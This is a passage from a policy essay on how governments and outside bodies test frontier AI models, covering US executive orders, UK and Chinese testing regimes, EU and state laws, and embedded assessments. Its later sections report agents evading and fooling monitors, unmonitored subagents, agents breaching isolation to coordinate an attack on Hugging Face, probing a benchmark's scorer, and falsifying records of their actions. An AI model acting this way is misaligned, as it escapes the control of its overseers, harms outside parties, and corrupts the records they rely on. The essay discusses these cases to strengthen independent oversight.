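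The American concern was reasonable, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government would want time to repair its own systems before more people got access to the model. A short delay would not necessarily have prevented British testing. The same official said that the United States had applied this policy to every new frontier model, and AISI had still tested several before their release. But companies often launch models soon after finishing them, so a US review could easily use up the time AISI needed.

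The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He had lobbied for the reversal and credited a gathering of developers and ministers hosted by King Charles with helping to secure it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

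Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. AISI had lost access to Anthropic's models by 1 September. British ministers have never confirmed that it lost access to other models.

The announcement also left some doubt about what access AISI had regained. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Politico had not named Google among the companies that received the request. The Zero Energy results are better evidence of access to OpenAI's models, because AISI could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards unless OpenAI had cooperated. They provide no evidence about Anthropic. When AISI published them, it said it planned to test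 other companies' models on the range.

De Zoete played down the loss of Mythos 5.1, telling MPs that AISI's relationships let it test a range of models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a good argument about capability, because if several companies' models improve at a similar rate, testing one gives some warning about the others. It is much less convincing for safeguards, which each company designs for itself. AISI could learn a great deal about AI hacking from GPT-6 Astra without learning whether Mythos 5.1 would refuse to help a hacker.

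The episode shows that a voluntary partnership may depend on the developer's home government as well as the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic had long-standing arrangements with AISI, and neither had publicly withdrawn, but the US government was able to interrupt the arrangements with a request. CAISI does not have this problem with American developers, although its access also depends on voluntary agreements.

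Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Parliament could give AISI the legal power to demand access, which would help if a company refused for its own reasons. It would help less if the US government objected, because an American developer might launch later in Britain, or not at all, rather than defy its own government.

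## Testing directed from the centre of government

The White House had begun to take charge of American testing before it interrupted British testing in September 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which security agencies decide which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed reflects that worry. It lets senior security officials decide what to test for but gives them no new power to make developers submit their models.

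### What the order requires

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, assigns the job of writing the test to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

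The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is slightly unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both.

The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with its trade secrets protected, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

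Under the order, the 30 days come before the date when the developer plans to give the model to those trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. CBS News describes the 30 days as a period before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. A bank or a power company could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals could use it to attack them. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

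Section 3(c) expressly rules out treating any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer breaks no rule by never submitting a model, and may release one the day after it crosses the threshold.

The order therefore sets targets from the centre of government but relies on developers to take part voluntarily. MITI also set targets centrally, but it could refuse a company foreign currency. The order offers developers closer work with security agencies, but the Congressional Research Service points out that in return they would face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. The Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

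The target is narrow. The ability to help someone make a pathogen, or a tendency to deceive its operators, would not make a model a covered frontier model. Officials chose a danger they could define in advance, as would be expected when central government directs the testing.

Refusing may still damage a company's relations with the government. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, reports that the White House's request about British testing left OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between withholding their models from AISI and displeasing the administration. A company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill on exports cannot treat such a request like one from an ordinary customer. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds'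 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026).

### The unpublished framework

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 10 September CBS News reported that it was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or reveal that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

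Protect Democracy asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records that officials had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

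The government had to supply an index of what it was withholding, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Seven pages is too short for a detailed test of hacking ability, so the benchmark is probably elsewhere. The government withheld the document under three exemptions, which broadly cover classified information, information that another law protects, and the government's internal deliberations and legal advice. The third exemption seems an odd one to use, because the order told officials to design the framework with developers, who are outside the government.

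Officials want to extend the framework to open-weight models once these reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to a Wired report of 12 August cited in the Russian site iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026). This suggests that officials are judging later models against ones they have already seen.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass them, or to fail them if it wanted to avoid designation. A hostile state could learn from a public benchmark which attacks American officials fear most and which they have not considered. The people who know most about these attacks work with classified information, which they could not contribute to a public test.

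These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. A hacker would gain nothing from learning how long a review lasts or how officials choose trusted partners. Companies that want early access to a powerful model have a commercial interest in knowing how to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody can assess an organisation's eligibility without published criteria, and proposes that NIST write them. AISI publicly described the design and results of Zero Energy, so a tester can disclose a good deal even about a difficult cyber test.

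The Federation mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's power, because the Treasury and CISA help write the benchmark. But all these officials work for the same president, so their agreement is a poor substitute for an outside check. If they set the threshold too high, the public might learn of the mistake only after an attack.

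The NSA is also a likely user of the models it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants a model for its own work has a strong reason to understand how well the model can hack, but less reason to publicise a finding that might delay it.

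### Who directs the testing centre

As a civilian body that published its findings, CAISI could have provided some of the missing outside scrutiny. About a week after Trump signed the order, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

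The halt annoyed some people in the administration, who thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the civilian centre's power. Advisers such as the investor David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow deployment, while Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to give security more weight. The dispute was about both how much testing to do and who should control it.

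The White House may have begun to take control of the centre before the order. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that around April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre with him. CNA relayed that account on 12 October, along with a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

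In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the three transfers have taken place. The centre had not resumed publishing, although Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

Critics say these changes make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who reports to the president's staff may hesitate to write that a favoured company's model is dangerous, and if findings are not published, outsiders would not notice that one had been softened. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

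On a more hopeful reading, the move could give the centre the influence it lacks. If its staff report to Cairncross and Kratsios, their findings should at least reach two of the people who make the big decisions.

Both readings could be right, because evaluators can gain influence over private decisions while losing the freedom to speak in public. So far, there is much better evidence that they have lost freedom. Anyone can verify that the centre has stopped publishing, but no known decision since the move shows that its findings now have more influence.

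Trump has created another central body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, which will cover biosecurity and control of models as well as cybersecurity. If officials act on the report, they might widen the government's targets beyond those in the June order. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

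A week earlier, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. In response, the task force announced that AI companies had to report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But it named no penalty for companies that failed to comply, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The demand may work while companies fear the administration, but a company that wanted to challenge it could reasonably ask which law it rested on.

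On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. Each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CAISSI has no role in any of the milestones the article lists. The centre of government is setting the timetable but leaving the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire.

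### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These were its most forceful interventions of the year, and they came before officials had finished the voluntary framework.

The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Export controls let the government require a licence before a company supplies certain goods or technology to foreigners, in some cases even those inside the United States. A developer that serves customers over the internet may find it hard to separate foreign users from the rest, which might explain why the model went offline.

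The ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because it limits only how officials can interpret one section of the order, and another section preserves departments' existing legal powers. Developers therefore faced a voluntary test and a compulsory restriction at the same time, with no published rule connecting the two.

Transformer gives the fullest account of how the restriction came about. Citing Politico, it lists seven officials who took part in the early discussions, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, was not on the list, although he was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

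Officials then argued over the terms on which Anthropic could restore access. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for demands closer to Sacks's views. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people the president listened to.

Test results probably helped start this episode, since officials would not have worried about the model's cyber capability without some evidence of it. They could have drawn on results from Anthropic or AISI as well as CAISI's late test. Transformer's view that CAISI's findings had little influence is plausible, but the NSA may have contributed a classified assessment that no journalist has seen.

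Even less is known about GPT-5.6. Transformer does not report what officials were waiting for when they delayed it. They may have wanted a particular result, time to repair government systems, or a concession from OpenAI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the approval meant the model had passed a test.

Better evaluations would not have settled either case, because no public rule specified what should follow from a given result. The framework does not obviously change this, since a designation under the order leads to an offer of early access, and any further restriction requires officials to use some other power. A developer that hands over a model may worry that it is supplying the evidence for an export control. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

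Anthropic seems to have become more cautious. When it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited the model to a group of American organisations and announced that it was coordinating with the US government on wider access, according to Enikos.gr. This is close to the staged release to trusted partners that the framework's designers wanted. But the company had recently been subject to the compulsory alternative, so its cooperation is weak evidence that voluntary testing works by itself.

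### China's registration system and its safety association

Chinese officials have the legal authority that their American counterparts lack. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under the measures, a company that offers the public a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Officials can also inspect a service and require its provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data.

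TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks under five headings, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of people's rights. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

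The company then has to test whether the model refuses the right questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. A company that fails cannot lawfully launch the service.

Officials also run tests themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* reported that staff from the CAC's local offices were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that it took months of guessing and adjusting to pass. Companies can therefore be unsure what examiners want even when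 a published standard gives exact percentages.

The system's main weakness for frontier safety is what it covers. TC260-003 advises companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these. The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a powerful model that a developer used only for its own research.

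In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory tested leading models for help with cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as for deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. It concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines", though several were in a zone that called for stronger safeguards.

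The laboratory belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts presented in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to AISI and the American institute. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. It has no large testing staff of its own. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that at that stage it mainly represented China in international discussions and had done little to support testing at home.

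China's arrangement for frontier risks looks more like the networked model than the American one does, even though China is usually thought of as the more centralised country. The association's members bring their own researchers and contacts with companies, and no single ministry directs them all. But the association lacks what made DARPA's managers effective, because it has no large budget to steer research and cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

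### Expertise in one place, authority in another

These arrangements suggest that in both countries the people with the expertise to test frontier models are not the people with authority over them. In the United States, CAISSI's evaluators understand the models but cannot compel a developer or bind a minister, while the officials who settled the terms for Mythos were mostly lawyers, financiers and political staff. In China, researchers at places like the Shanghai laboratory can test for deception and self-replication, while the CAC, which can stop a launch, has designed its examinations around the content of models' answers.

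The claim holds better for some dangers than for others. The NSA has great expertise in hacking, and its director now decides which models are covered, so the United States has brought technical knowledge of cyber capability close to the centre of government. But it has not settled what consequences follow from the tests. The CAC is also good at what it tests for, because it has extensive experience of judging whether a text will offend the Chinese leadership.

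The gap in expertise is widest for dangers that nobody can yet define well, such as models that deceive their operators. Most of the experts on these dangers work for developers or a few research groups. The government could hire some of them, but CAISSI has a small budget and can't afford many people whom OpenAI or Anthropic also want to hire.

Giving the evaluators legal authority would be the most direct remedy, and some members of Congress have explored partial versions. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether the centre needs more powers or should move out of NIST. Transformer reports that lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has its own supercomputers and long experience with classified weapons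 work, which would help with chemical and biological tests.

Giving evaluators the power to block a launch worth billions would make developers more guarded, though, and would attract more political pressure than CAISI ever did. The AEC had the power to license reactors, and its commissioners still overrode their own experts. Closing the gap helps only if the people with authority have to explain their decisions when they ignore the evidence.

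### A single state-led project

State ownership would close the gap differently, by making AI developers work for the officials who make the decisions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He thought that private start-ups could not protect such a technology from foreign spies, and that it needed a proper chain of command. He did not expect the state to seize the companies outright, and suggested that they might instead become something like defence contractors.

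In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI before China. Safety testing was at most a secondary benefit. Other proposals put safety first. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that several countries jointly run the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

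A project of either kind would solve most of the access problem. Government evaluators could test every version of a model, including those the developer never meant to release, and read all the logs. They would not need a company's consent or have to finish before its launch date. They could also examine how the project used its own models internally, which neither Executive Order 14409 nor China's registration system covers. If the country had only one project, its managers would no longer have to fear a domestic rival overtaking them during a long test.

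Officials running a state project might still fear a foreign rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American crash programme would alarm China and could provoke it into sabotage. If they are right, a state project could face at least as much pressure as a company to cut testing short, and people could also argue that delay endangers the nation.

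Ownership would also not reveal unknown targets. The evaluators would have more evidence, which should help them notice odd behaviour, but fewer independent people would be looking at it. When AISI could not get Mythos 5.1, it could still learn something about AI hacking from OpenAI's Astra. With a single project, there would be no second developer's model to compare.

The Soviet nuclear industry shows how badly a state can check its own product. The state designed, built, ran and regulated the reactors at Chernobyl. In 1983, engineers at another plant with the same type of reactor found that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by an expert group that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, the designers told the other plants about the problem and promised changes that they did not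 make. The flaw contributed to the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. The engineers had full access to the reactor and found the flaw, but no independent body was strong enough to force the designers to fix it.

Soviet secrecy made that case extreme, and a democracy might do better. The American nuclear weapons programme has kept some checks even though the state owns the weapons and the laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the explosive nuclear parts, compete and review each other's work. By law, the laboratory directors must assess the weapons every year and use teams of experts to challenge the conclusions. The secretaries of energy and defence must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged.

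An AI project could copy the rule about unaltered reports quite easily. CAISSI could use such a rule even without nationalisation, since it would protect evaluators who report to the White House. The rivalry would be harder to copy, because a single project is usually meant to gather the best researchers and most of the computing power in one place. A government could fund two laboratories and let each test the other's models, but it would lose some of the speed and secrecy that supporters of a single project want.

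Some objections to centralisation go beyond testing. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, judged that it would probably concentrate power dangerously, while its effects on the race with China and on security were uncertain. The few people in charge of the only advanced AI system could use it against political opponents, and no rival company would have a comparable system with which to resist or expose them. An evaluator inside the project would depend on those same people for access, salary and permission to speak.

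Full ownership may not be the most likely course. In *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke (2024) expected the US government to gain control of AI companies gradually, through regulation, contracts and security requirements. The events of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well. The government restricted one company's models, delayed another's and asked both to withhold new ones from a foreign ally, all without buying a share in either. This gave it considerable control over releases, but not the routine access to logs, staff and internal models that an owner would have.

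## Testing required by law and carried out by third parties

A government that wants regular access to a developer's logs, staff and internal models can pass a law requiring the developer to let outside experts in, without having to buy the company. Governments already handle company accounts this way, by requiring large firms to hire private accountants as auditors.

Mandated third-party testing applies the same idea to AI. The state requires the testing, and outside bodies supply most of the expertise. The developer cannot withdraw as it could from a voluntary partnership. Officials also do not have to choose each danger and build each test themselves, as they do for hacking under Executive Order 14409.

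The model assumes that lawmakers can write a general duty before anyone knows the exact test. A legislature can tell developers to assess "catastrophic risks" and leave assessors to work out, year by year, what that involves. This suits a technology whose dangers keep changing, but someone eventually has to define the terms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, cites a 2022 American law on the reporting of cyber incidents by critical infrastructure companies. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

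The model also depends on enough competent and independent assessors existing already or appearing once the law creates demand for them. This is the riskier assumption, because few organisations carry out these assessments today.

### Testing duties and auditing duties

The EU AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers may do all of this testing themselves, but Article 55 requires them to use up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

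Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant appendix, under which signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory can do without these evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The drafters evidently doubted that there would always be enough evaluators, since they also exempt a signatory that searched early and found nobody qualified. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

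Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they might not cover a model that a company kept entirely for its own research.

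California's SB 53 covers models used internally, but only by requiring disclosure. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers write these assessments themselves, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. Yearly outside audits of compliance begin in 2028, but they need not include any new tests. An auditor can check a specific promise, such as having third parties test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, but a developer that promises little may pass the audit easily.

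Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by their certified models. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* describes a similar federal scheme that Dean Ball proposed before he joined the White House science office. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. As introduced, neither bill would require developers to have their models tested.

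Developers might seek certification voluntarily if it protected them from lawsuits. But if every certificate gave the same protection, developers would have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. If officials knew enough about testing to identify lax certifiers, the state could revoke their licences.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes some of the same measures without a law. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. The signatories are supposed to have auditors by the end of 2026, more than a year before the Illinois audits begin.

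| Measure | Must the developer test its models? | Must outsiders take part? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they pose systemic risk | No, but the Commission may appoint experts | Yes, the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, as evaluators, with two exceptions | Only indirectly, through the Act |
| California SB 53 | It must disclose how it assesses risk | No | Yes, the state |
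| Illinois SB 315 | It must disclose how it assesses risk | Yes, as yearly auditors from 2028 | Yes, the state |
| White House Accord | It promises internal controls | Yes, as auditors | No |

A common objection to these audits is that they check paperwork more than models. Even a supporter, OpenAI's head of global affairs Lehane (2026), credits Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* with requiring "independent verification of key disclosures". Checking disclosures has some value, since an auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it had promised. But accurate documents can still mislead. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic. An auditor who checked only that figure would not have learned that the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running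 on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Assessors inside the company

An assessor who works inside the company is more likely to find such a gap. In the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose, evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar safety work, and the developer must give a reason if it refuses a request for information.

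The evaluators would gather evidence from the company's systems, staff and documents, and compare what they learned from each. With access to the monitoring system, they can check whether it detects harmful actions and whether a person sees the alarm in time to act. Engineers can tell them about habits and known weaknesses that nobody has written down. Incident reports show how the company handled earlier alarms.

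Each kind of access has drawbacks. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt other work, and employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is in the room. Documents can end up in court. For example, a judge ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

A visit of fixed length is easiest to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something important. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence, because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon go out of date. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the developer's staff, so colleagues based outside the company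 should review their findings.

The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they made it look bad. The evaluators would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. Some developers might want an exit clause that let them block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. Such a clause would probably persuade more companies to take part, but they would be most likely to use it when the findings were worst.

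Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body if the response was poor. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to a government agency for the worst cases, but expect developers to resist this while assessments are voluntary. They add that under a voluntary scheme, a company that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment and lawsuits it could avoid by keeping them out. Both problems are good arguments for a legal duty. None of the laws described above requires a company to host resident evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised a review team desks, company laptops and "ongoing access", and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

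### Three weeks at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee suggested the first embedded assessment, in which METR tested Anthropic's agent monitoring, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's evaluator, David Rein, substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions.

METR (2026) reports that Rein found ways for agents to avoid monitoring and simple, reliable ways to fool the monitors. He called one of these a "pretty severe vulnerability". A bug had also left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Rein suspected that agents could exploit roughly 5 to 20 more basic faults in the system. He still thought the monitoring would very likely catch a badly misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) within a few days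 or weeks, but only after some of its attacks had succeeded.

Agents at the time were not good enough to exploit most of these weaknesses. Rein wrote a test with 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model got 59 per cent right, where guessing would give about 50. A human researcher got about 90 per cent, though on only 12 of the questions. Rein admitted that much of his confidence rested on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. A more capable model, or one trained on the relevant code, might know, so this reason for confidence could soon stop applying.

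The exercise shows that one skilled outsider can find real faults in a few weeks, and that a developer may fix some of them quickly. METR described no procedure for disagreements with the developer, so it is unclear what would happen in that case. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff saw a redacted version. METR published long extracts from it two months later. In its published account, METR did not mention any test of whether alarms reached the right people in time.

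### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

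OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had already had a warning from an earlier incident. On 26 June, an agent had gained full control of the store, and agents were leaving each other messages there. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the flaw that had given the agents control, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved new experiments on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were using the new copy to communicate.

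METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research read the agents' recorded reasoning to find out why. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

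The agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have simply submitted the answers. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and the investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

A regulator is unlikely to write a test in advance for a thousand agents attacking another company because they misread the marking scheme. The investigation is therefore good evidence for giving assessors a broad duty and letting them pursue what they find. OpenAI helped the investigation by sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and making nine researchers available for detailed questions.

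The investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in, and received a broader set of almost 1,200 only for the last visit. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

They could not read all of this themselves, so they used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. METR reports that the analysis agents made several errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

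OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents, and the company's plans to prevent another accident. Readers of the report therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except the basic scope and terms of the work. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report indicates. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, on the day both organisations published their reports, that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

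METR was unusually frank about its incentives. It depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. METR says this worry affected its judgement when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. A captured evaluator would probably not have admitted this, but the problem shows why evaluators' access should not depend on developers inviting them.

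METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes without waiting for an airline to ask. Similar authority for AI investigators would let them set their own scope and worry much less about offending the company hosting them.

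### Who pays the assessor

METR did not charge OpenAI for its work, although it used about $400,000 worth of free computing. An industry that does yearly audits can't depend on unpaid work. Illinois requires each developer to hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The 737 MAX case showed how badly safety checks can fail when the manufacturer pays the people doing them.

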